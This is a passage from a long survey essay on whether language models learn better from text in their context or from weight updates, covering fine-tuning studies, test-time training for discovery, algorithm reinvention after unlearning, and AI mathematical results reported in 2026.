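The advantage was smaller in a larger invented world. Lampinen and colleagues made this world by taking facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts, probably because other facts supported the same answer. For example, training on "eagles have wings" helps a model reverse "birds include eagles". Neither method did well when the model was told only which larger category something belonged to and had to infer everything else about it.

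Two further results suggest that a book full of new terms is harder to use in context than a book about fictional people. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model's accuracy in context fell sharply. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in context than after fine-tuning.

The test closest to learning a new concept used an invented operation called the derivatoid, which resembles differentiation in calculus. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin x into "meep x". For a product, it adds the original product to the product of the two derivatoids:

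35ˣ × sin x → (sin x × 35ˣ) + (x³⁵ × meep x)

The model saw only worked examples and had to apply the operation to new combinations. Context worked better than fine-tuning with a handful of examples, but as the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved steadily while context hardly improved. Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they look like the difference between reading and practice on a small scale.

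### Training on conclusions as well as facts

Lampinen and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy for the reversal curse. They put the training documents in Gemini's context and had it write out what followed from them, including reversals and links between documents. They then added these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned the model again. The model did about as well on the celebrity test as it had with the facts in context, and it did better on many of the other tests.

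The inferences added no information, since "femp are more dangerous than glon" already implies that glon are less dangerous than femp. But a model fine-tuned on a fact apparently learns to produce that fact without learning most of its consequences, unless they appear in the training data too.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) reports the same gap, using 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and the model then has to give the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered such questions correctly when the news was in context, but did poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

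The best remedy was to have the model write questions about the news, answer them with the news in its context, and then train on the questions and answers. After this training, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the news in context. Training on paraphrases of the news helped less.

When Park, Zhang and Tanaka put the news item before each question and answer in the training text, the models learned almost nothing, an effect they call contextual shadowing. Training changes the weights in proportion to how badly the model predicts the text, and with the definition of addiplication in its context, the model already predicts 28 well. A textbook normally defines a term and then uses it, so training on whole chapters could have the same problem. Fine-tuning also sometimes made a model worse at using the news in context, though longer training often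 reversed this.

### A search that training had already done

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, produced the best-known result in favour of the weights. They trained a small transformer from scratch on facts about invented entities and their attributes, such as age. For some entities the training data never gave the age, only comparisons with others. Suppose the facts include these:

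- Ann is younger than Bo.
- Bo is 30, and Cy is 35.
- Cy is younger than Dan.

Ann must be younger than Dan, though the facts give neither age. This is easy to work out from a handful of facts, but in the experiment each entity in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each go-between like Bo in more than 900. Wang and colleagues gave large models either all the facts about one attribute, about 28,200 on average, or about 5,400 that were certain to include the ones needed. There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

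| Model | Where the facts were | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All in context | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selected facts in context | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Selected facts in context | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Small transformer | Weights | 99.3% | not tested |

Gemini did so badly when it reasoned first because it usually answered that the facts did not settle the question, which counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues looked inside the small transformer and found that it had inferred most of the missing ages during training. It could therefore look up two stored ages and compare them, while the large models had to search thousands of facts for every question. Inferring the ages in advance is close to what Anderson meant by knowledge compilation.

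However, the comparison puts context at a disadvantage. The small transformer was trained only on these facts, while the large models, which are now very old, had to start from an unsorted list. A current agent could probably write a short program to narrow down everyone's age and save the results in a file. The comparison still shows that training can turn scattered facts into a conclusion that isn't stated in any of them, and make it available in one forward pass.

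### Two-step questions and training past memorisation

The small transformer needed a surprising amount of training. Wang and colleagues describe this most fully for two-step questions, such as what year Barack's wife was born. The model has to find that his wife is Michelle and that she was born in 1964, without writing anything down. In one experiment, the training data contained 40,000 single facts of this kind and about 270,000 worked answers to two-step questions.

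After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised more than 99% of the training data but got at most 9.2% of new two-step questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorising every answer separately takes more storage than learning the facts and a rule for combining them, and training slowly favours the solution that needs less storage. The model learned the rule sooner when there were more worked answers for each fact. With 18 worked answers per fact, it got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished memorising the training data.

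But the model never applied the rule to facts it had seen only on their own, and its accuracy on two-step questions about them was still zero after two million training steps. It looked up Barack's wife in its lower layers and her year of birth in its upper layers, so it needed a second copy of the birth year there. Training had stored that copy only for facts that served as the second step in some worked answer. The model does not have this problem when it compares two ages, because it can look up both in the same layers.

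Byrnes argues that knowledge in context is limited because results cannot move down to lower layers. Two-step questions show that the same limit can affect knowledge in the weights. A model avoids the limit in both cases if it writes the intermediate answer, such as "Michelle", before looking up her year of birth.

The long training may also achieve less than it seems to. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a follow-up from January 2026, studied a transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers. The paper reports that the model followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, and that a model that had grokked did not necessarily generalise to new facts.

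### Why the experiments disagree

Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini for 200 to 1,000 steps, mostly on plain statements of fact. Wang and colleagues trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, on data with several worked inferences for every fact. When Lampinen and colleagues added worked inferences to their training data, most of the disagreement between the two studies went away.

The questions differed too. Reversing a fact takes one sentence, which attention can find easily. Comparing Ann with Dan takes four facts out of thousands, and Bo and Cy don't appear in the question. Training also has a clear advantage when the answer depends on something unstated, like Ann's approximate age, because the model can work it out once and use it in every later question. With the facts in context, a model has to work it out each time unless it writes the result down.

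### How a text gets into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a text as it would with the text. It takes three steps:

1. A model writes questions about the text.
2. The model answers them with the text in its context, and a program records the probability it gives to each token.
3. Training adjusts a copy of the model, which sees only the questions, until its probabilities come close to the recorded ones.

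If p is the probability of an answer with the text and q its probability without the text, training tries to reduce

loss = sum over answers of p × log₂(p / q)

Suppose the model with the text gives 28 a probability of 0.9 and 24 a probability of 0.1 for the addiplication of 3 and 4, and the copy without the text reverses these probabilities. The loss is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits, and it falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The copy also learns any mistakes in the original answers.

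This is slow, because it takes many questions to cover a text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid training on each text separately by using a second network. This network reads a text through the language model's own activations and produces an adapter for the language model in one step. It was trained on about 3.2 million texts to produce adapters that make the language model answer as if it had the text in its context. Once trained, it produces an adapter for a new text in a fraction of a second.

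They compared the methods on 100 short passages from SQuAD, a reading test, using Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights:

| Method | Score, as a share of the score with the passage in context | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
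| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |

The last row shows what is possible when the method knows the question in advance, which is rarely the case in practice.

Doc-to-LoRA retained less of the model's in-context score on harder material. It retained 90.6% on a test of applying a passage to a new situation, but 65.5% on one that requires counting and arithmetic. On questions about research papers it retained about 53%, and the model had scored only 0.38 out of 1 on those questions even with the paper in its context.

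Answering a question about a 128,000-token document took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in context, and less than 50 megabytes with an adapter. But adapters could interfere with the model's existing knowledge. After Charakorn and colleagues turned an unrelated book chapter into an adapter, the model's score on SQuAD questions without the passages fell from 0.175 to 0.126. They suspect that the network had learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just read.

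Later, *Internalizer* (2026) generated such adapters for a much larger model, with 284 billion weights. With an adapter for a document it had never seen, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without one. This measures how well the model can repeat a text, which is the lowest level of having a concept, and the developers have not yet tested the adapters on real tasks. The documents had at most 4,096 tokens, about 1% of a long textbook. Doc-to-LoRA produces each layer's adapter separately, while a method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces them all together. *vSFT* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which receive new adapters as a supervisor comments on their work.

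### A model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes the material it trains on. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains an adapter on them. A program then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the model trains to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

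They tested SEAL on SQuAD passages with Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, which can understand the passages when it has them in context:

| Training material | Correct after learning one passage | Correct after learning 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
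| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, as in the experiments with invented facts. Learning to write better notes helped about as much as having a much stronger model write them. Still, the model gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions about passages that would have taken up very little of its context.

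The outer loop is slow because each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test. The model tried five sets for each of 50 passages and did this twice, which comes to four to six hours of computing. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, in which a model sees a few coloured grids with their transformed versions and has to transform a new grid the same way. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in context. With SEAL, 72.5% of its attempts at training itself led to the right answer. But the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, so the difference is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

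In MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger calls models' inability to update themselves one of the key barriers to meaningful scientific research. SEAL's results only weakly support this view, because they mostly concern recall of facts from short passages that the model could already use in context.

### What weight updates overwrite

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities through new training. One reason for it, according to Chlon and Huang, is that a model with a fixed number of weights can store only a fixed number of bits, so new material has to share that space with everything the model learned before. Their proof sets only an upper limit on storage, though, and models can forget long before they run out of space if training changes weights that old abilities depend on.

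Notes can overwrite things too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without a long chain of thought. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or a playbook of lessons, and others changed its weights. One weight method, self-distillation, uses the previous version of the model as a teacher to keep the new version from changing too much.

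| What changed | Rewritten instructions or playbook | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks, one after another | Rapid gains, which mostly disappeared at the next task | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia, from month to month | Largest gains on changed facts, but losses on unchanged ones | Self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts, while reinforcement learning made smaller gains without such losses |
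| Share prices after companies' annual reports | No improvement on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, while reinforcement learning got worse |

The result for share prices is shakier than the others, because few later years were left to test by the time self-distillation did well.

A fourth test used chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Putting a playbook in the context of a 32-billion-weight model raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successes raised its rate from zero to 40%. The models and the teaching differed, so we can't tell from these figures whether context or weights work better.

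The paper concludes that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of these settings. But the methods it tested carried one prompt from task to task and edited it for each new one. A developer could avoid much of the forgetting by saving the old prompt and restoring it when the old task returned. A change to the weights is just as easy to undo if it is an adapter, but harder if training has altered the whole model.

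### Training both at once

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated between improving a set of prompts and updating a model's weights by reinforcement learning. Every six weight updates, another model criticised the trained model's attempts and proposed better prompts. Task-specific advice could then go into the prompts instead of the weights.

They compared this with reinforcement learning alone on predicting the output of programs, on mathematics, and on checking claims against several documents:

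| Task | Training steps needed to match reinforcement learning's best score | Estimated ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Estimated ceiling, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program output | One third as many | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | About 70% as many | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims | One third as many | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The combination also did better than prompts alone. It reached the same score while changing the model's behaviour up to 70% less, on a standard measure of how far the probabilities had moved from the original model's.

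This seems to have kept the model able to learn. Tiwari and colleagues took models that had trained on mathematics and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train them to check claims. The model from the combined method learned almost as well as one without the mathematics training. The model previously trained with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. In a run that switched tasks every 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone gained at most 2.6 percentage points on the second task, program output, while the combined method gained 21.3.

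These tasks required better use of familiar skills, and the model had only 8 billion weights. But the results are a good argument against treating context and weights as competing options. Tiwari and colleagues suggest keeping quick, task-specific lessons in the text and slowly training the weights on what is more widely useful.

### Measuring both in bits

Chlon and Huang's equation for the value of context and of fine-tuning also gives a rule for choosing between them. A context memory can save at most the bits that the text in its window provides, plus those saved by knowing what sort of answer to expect. If fine-tuning saves more than that, it must be better than any memory limited to that window. By the same reasoning, context can be provably better than a small adapter, which can hold only a few bits.

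They tested the rule on a transformer with about 104,000 weights that learned simple regression problems. The context held the last 8 or 16 examples, while fine-tuning could use up to 1,024. When all the examples fitted in the window, context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. Fine-tuning overtook context at 128 examples for the 8-example window and at 256 for the 16-example window. The rule could settle 25 of the 64 comparisons, all correctly.

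Chlon and Huang also found a case in which fine-tuning did better even though the context contained all the same information. GPT-2 had four passages of Shakespeare in its context, and fine-tuning on the same passages still saved 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token on new ones. The old model must have been failing to use what was in its context. They attribute the loss to the general character of the text, such as its style, which GPT-2 did not fully pick up from four passages. A better model could avoid this failure with the same context.

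### Which uses favour which place

Context is usually the better place for a text that a model needs only a few times, that may soon change, or that has to be quoted exactly. The model can use the text immediately, its existing abilities don't change, and it can combine facts in ways it wasn't trained to. Fine-tuning on a new definition alone is clearly worse than putting the definition in context if the model only has to apply it on request.

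Storing knowledge in the weights works better when the same material comes up thousands of times, when there are far more examples than fit in the context window, or when the model must combine many facts without writing out intermediate steps. Weights also seem better suited to using a concept unprompted, since a model with only a definition in context must first detect that it applies. None of these experiments tests this directly, because their questions nearly always name their subject.

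Context distillation, SEAL and the self-written questions all succeeded in getting knowledge into the weights, but each begins with a model that reads a text in context and works out what follows from it. This matters for Byrnes's argument because a model that could make no sense of a linear algebra textbook in context would write bad answers and then train on them. Fine-tuning would help such a model only if someone else supplied worked exercises or a program could check its attempts.

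A model that understood only the book's first chapter could write exercises on it, train on them, and begin the second chapter with knowledge of matrices already in its weights. It would then need to follow only a short chain of new definitions in each chapter, as a student does. A model with fixed weights would have to rely on its notes from the first chapter instead. Comparing the two models chapter by chapter would test Byrnes's claim more directly than any comparison so far, since those mostly use isolated facts or short passages.

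## Discoveries with fixed weights and with training during the search

Open problems test whether a model can find an answer that no book contains. When a program can score every attempted solution, an open problem also allows a fairly direct comparison between context and weights. The same model can search for a better solution with its weights fixed, or it can train on its own attempts as it searches. Training during the search is called test-time training, because the model's weights change while it works on the problem.

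### Training on easier versions of a problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how AlphaProof learned over several weeks by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. Another model had translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems.

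AlphaProof kept training during the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It generated variations of the contest problems, trained on those it could prove, and continued until it could prove the original. Rute (2024), in a post on a forum for Lean users, relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

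AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Some problems took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours for all six. These results alone don't show how many problems the same model would have solved in three days with fixed weights. Olympiad problems also have known solutions and need no new concepts, so AlphaProof shows that a model can learn from material it makes up, but not that it can discover anything.

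### How TTT-Discover works

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied test-time training to open problems. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a program that can give any solution a numerical score, and it counts as a discovery anything that beats the best known score. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a new adapter for each problem in 50 rounds:

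1. A program picks starting points from a store of earlier solutions. It favours those with high scores, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried.
2. The model reads each starting point and writes 64 new solutions, for a total of 512.
3. The program scores the new solutions and adds them to the store.
4. Training adjusts the adapter so that the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the best ones.

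A full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, which is the wrong aim if only the best solution matters. Suppose three attempts from one starting point score 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average, so it adjusts the model by −1, 0 and +1, and the middling attempt has no effect. TTT-Discover instead gives an attempt with score R the adjustment

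e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

If β is 2, the three adjustments are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now makes the middling attempt less likely too. A larger β puts even more weight on the best attempt. The method chooses β separately for each starting point, and a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from the original.

One of the problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups. Subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to make the most frequent difference occur as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four differences that occur once each. For very large n, mathematicians want the smallest possible ratio of the most frequent difference's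 count to n.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Same model, 25,600 separate attempts with fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
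| Graphics-chip program, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover set records on four of these five problems. It also beat every entry in a second programming contest and improved a method for removing noise from single-cell data. It matched the best known results on packing circles into a square, and on another graphics-chip task it did no better than the best human.

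TTT-Discover improved on the previous AI record for Erdős's problem by 16 times as much as that record had improved on the human one, though both improvements are tiny. The model also beat the old record with fixed weights and without seeing its earlier attempts. On the single-cell data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, an evolutionary search using the same model with fixed weights scored 0.70, and the best existing method scored 0.64. So on some problems training added little to what the model could already do.

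### The same search with fixed weights

Training mattered more for the graphics-chip program, which speeds up a calculation used in predicting the shapes of proteins. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the search on this problem with and without its two main parts:

| What the model could use | Best running time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Neither training nor earlier solutions | 5,352 |
| Training only | 5,274 |
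| Earlier solutions in context, with fixed weights | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |

Most of the improvement came from having earlier solutions in context. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but the model needed both to beat the best human program. The kind of training also mattered, since ordinary reinforcement learning combined with earlier solutions reached only 1,986 microseconds. Each result is the best program from a single run, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

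In this comparison, the model with fixed weights had little more than an earlier solution to start from. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the search procedures of TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, but replaced the training with two files of notes that the model itself wrote and updated. One file contained practical guidelines, such as what had made programs crash, and the other contained strategies that the model extracted from changes that had raised the score. Before each new attempt, the model chose a strategy and worked out how to apply it to the current program.

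| Problem | Fixed weights, no notes | Test-time training | Fixed weights with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

These figures are for gpt-oss-120b. Notes also beat training with two smaller models, and on two other problems. With one of the smaller models, notes took less than a fifth of the computation and roughly half the time that training did. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried combining notes with training on two problems, and the scores on both were worse than with notes alone.

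Notes may have helped by carrying ideas from one line of search to another. On the second autocorrelation inequality, 24.7% of the starting points chosen with notes combined an idea from their own line with one from elsewhere, compared with 18.6% of those chosen with training.

The evidence that notes work better than training is still fairly thin. Liu, Chen and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, and many of the differences in score are very small. They also didn't test the graphics-chip problem, where training had made the most difference. But their results make it hard to argue that a model's own notes are of little use in research, at least when the model already knows the concepts involved.

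In these cases, the model's solutions relied on standard methods it already knew, such as gradient descent, linear programming and simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The organisers of the graphics-chip competition thought the model took an approach similar to that of the best human programs but carried it out better. These were discoveries in the sense that they beat a record, but they needed no new concept.

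Two other methods from October 2026 train one model and keep another model's weights fixed. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the search which changes of plan to suggest, and a stronger, fixed model carries them out. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), the trained model redesigns the "harness" that guides the fixed model through its search. The fixed model benefits from the training in both cases.

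### Whether models can teach themselves new concepts

In the discussion of his post, Byrnes also claimed that a closed group of models could not come up with useful new concepts and then get them into their own weights. He accepts that a model training on its own output would count as real continual learning, but doubts that it would get far.

AlphaProof and TTT-Discover both improved by training on their own work, but neither is a clear case of a model learning a concept it had invented. AlphaProof got better at proving statements written in existing mathematical language, most of them derived from problems that people had set. TTT-Discover trains an adapter to solve one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test whether anything in the adapter helped with other problems.

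Both systems also relied on a program to judge their attempts. When a commenter mentioned a similar system for mathematics, Byrnes replied that it used Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed. Automatic checking is a major advantage because it prevents a model from training on its own mistakes, which can happen in context distillation.

But Lean cannot check whether a concept is useful. It accepts a pointless definition just as it accepts the definition of a matrix. A training program could reward definitions that make later proofs shorter or easier to find, but neither system did this.

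Byrnes's reply is a good reason not to expect the same progress in fields without automatic checks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that TTT-Discover can't yet handle such fields, or even problems scored only as pass or fail. The reply is a weaker objection within mathematics, because a checker is always available there and a model that invented new mathematics using Lean would still have invented it.

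### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

Researchers can test invention more directly by removing a known idea from a model and seeing whether the model can find it again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried this with 20 classic algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). Training models from scratch without these algorithms would have cost too much, so the researchers used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge. They asked models about an algorithm and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, the models' answers revealed nothing about the algorithm on at least 90% of test questions, on average.

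The models then had to write a program that was fast enough to need the forgotten algorithm or something equally good. They could run code, and after each failure a copy of the same model criticised the attempt. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, as many with a general hint, and as many with a step-by-step explanation. These are some results for Gemma 4, with 12 billion weights:

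| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Shortest route through a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Euclid | Largest common divisor of two numbers | 37.5% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
| Prim | Cheapest way to connect all points | 3.1% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Moore | Majority winner in a list of votes | 0.0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Strassen | Faster multiplication of matrices | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
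| Average of all 20 | | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

There were nine algorithms that none of the three models ever recovered without a hint. Criticism kept the models working longer but did not help them find any algorithm they had otherwise missed.

Gemma 4 never found Strassen's method by itself, but with the same weights it wrote a working program 88.3% of the time when its context explained the steps. An explanation in context was therefore enough for the model to apply an algorithm that it had failed to find.

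Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, so some of the successes may have come from memory. It could also damage related skills, although the success with explanations suggests that the models could still program well. In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged but prevented models from writing an algorithm's name. Recovery rates still fell by 19% to 39%. They conclude that the models depended heavily on memory, but banning a word may also disrupt a chain of thought for reasons unrelated to memory.

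The models in the unlearning tests had only 4 to 12 billion weights, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading models. In autumn 2026, much stronger models made discoveries on two of the problems that these models did badly on, connecting points with a short network and multiplying matrices.

### Models that had never seen zero in a sum

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people cannot learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have. To learn it, they would have to form a hypothesis about it, and they could not express that hypothesis in their existing concepts. The psychologist Susan Carey proposed that people can get around this problem by learning a symbol as a placeholder and working out its meaning as they use it. For example, many children can recite the numbers up to ten before they can reliably hand over three toys when asked.

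In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested small models on the number zero. They trained the models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every sum in which zero was one of the numbers or the whole answer. The symbol 0 still appeared in answers like 10. This put the models in much the same position as the Babylonians, who used a symbol to mark an empty place in a number but had no number zero.

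None of the models could do sums with zero before training on examples of them, but they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned English from text without arithmetic needed about half as many. The difficulty was specific to zero and did not occur when the researchers left out a different digit.

The study did not compare learning in the weights with learning in context, so it does not show that new concepts must be learned into the weights. In the main experiments, no model received an explanation of zero in its context. The largest of these models had 124 million weights, the size of an early version of GPT-2, and was probably too weak to learn much from an explanation anyway. The study also includes some larger models, but their training text already contained numbers and mathematics. The more relevant finding is that prior knowledge of language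 made the new concept easier to learn. Today's models have far more prior knowledge, so they may need little new material.

### How OpenAI's model found its proofs

In autumn 2026, AI models solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 others. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the number of results in that release at 372.

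*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Models normally run with fixed weights, so this suggests that the weights stayed the same while the model worked on each proof. It isn't proof that they did, because a system can train on its own attempts without further prompts, as AlphaProof did.

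Only 24 days passed between the start of training and the announcement of the first 100 results, so the model may have continued to train between problems, perhaps on its own earlier proofs. If so, a concept it invented in one proof could have been in its weights by the time it started another. Nobody can tell from the published proofs whether this happened.

### A new code for Unique Games

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about networks in which each point needs one of several colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If every rule can be satisfied at once, a program can easily find the colours by choosing one for the first point and following the links, starting again with another colour if the rules conflict. The conjecture says that when some rules always conflict, no efficient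 program can tell networks where almost all the rules can hold at once from networks where hardly any can (assuming that P ≠ NP, as nearly all experts believe).

Proofs in this area usually encode a possible answer very redundantly, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. A standard code, called the long code, records the result of every possible yes-or-no question about the answer, so a two-bit answer needs 16 entries and a three-bit answer needs 256.

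Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper the night it came out. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, different from both the long code and the more recent short code. She complained that much of the paper was unclear and that its citations were often irrelevant. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code.

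The new code is a problem for Byrnes's argument whether or not the weights of OpenAI's model changed during the work. If they were fixed, the model invented a construction and then reasoned about it using only its context. If they changed, the model may have put its own invention into them, which Byrnes says a closed group of models cannot do.

He could reply that Lean checked the proof, so the system had outside help, or that the code only combines familiar ideas, such as recursion and error-correcting codes, in an unfamiliar way. The line between combining old ideas and forming a new concept is unclear, since a matrix is also just a table of numbers with rules for adding and multiplying. But linear algebra consists of many concepts that depend on one another, and a single new code is a much smaller invention.

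Moshkovitz's messages also contain an informal test of learning from context. She found the paper impossible to read without AI, so she asked Astra what the paper claimed about one component, specifically when a checker should accept or reject an answer. Astra pieced together reasonable claims from statements throughout the paper. OpenAI had published the paper that day, so Astra had presumably seen the new code only in its context, although the paper is dated 23 September and OpenAI could have trained Astra on it before publication. This is a single anecdote, and Astra was explaining the code rather than extending it, but the task was much closer to reading a difficult textbook than most tests that researchers have designed.

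On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that hardly any human had yet understood any of the new proofs, so it is too early to judge the code by whether other mathematicians have found a use for it. The field had also been making progress without AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone while rumours of the AI proof were spreading.

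### Faster matrix multiplication and its limit

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices if you divide each into four blocks and treat the blocks as numbers. Doubling n then multiplies the work by 7 rather than 8, so the work grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. Later methods lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

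In October, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.37 is about three billion and n^(9/4) is one billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which also affect real running times. Aaronson notes that the method takes a completely different approach from the previous record, so the model did more than refine earlier work. But a different approach can still combine known ideas.

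In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof shocked him even more than the answer, because he had never expected that proving any limit above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, so the model's conclusion also contradicted what its training text would have suggested.

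Another result from the same week may point towards known ideas. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had wanted to prove that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This means that no short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix. (For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc.) Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released one later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

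The two proofs give different estimates of how long the calculation must be, so they probably use different arguments. If two companies' models could solve the problem at almost the same time, the existing literature may have contained most of what they needed. However, Anthropic's paper, or the knowledge that a proof existed, may have helped OpenAI's model.

### A proof too long for any context

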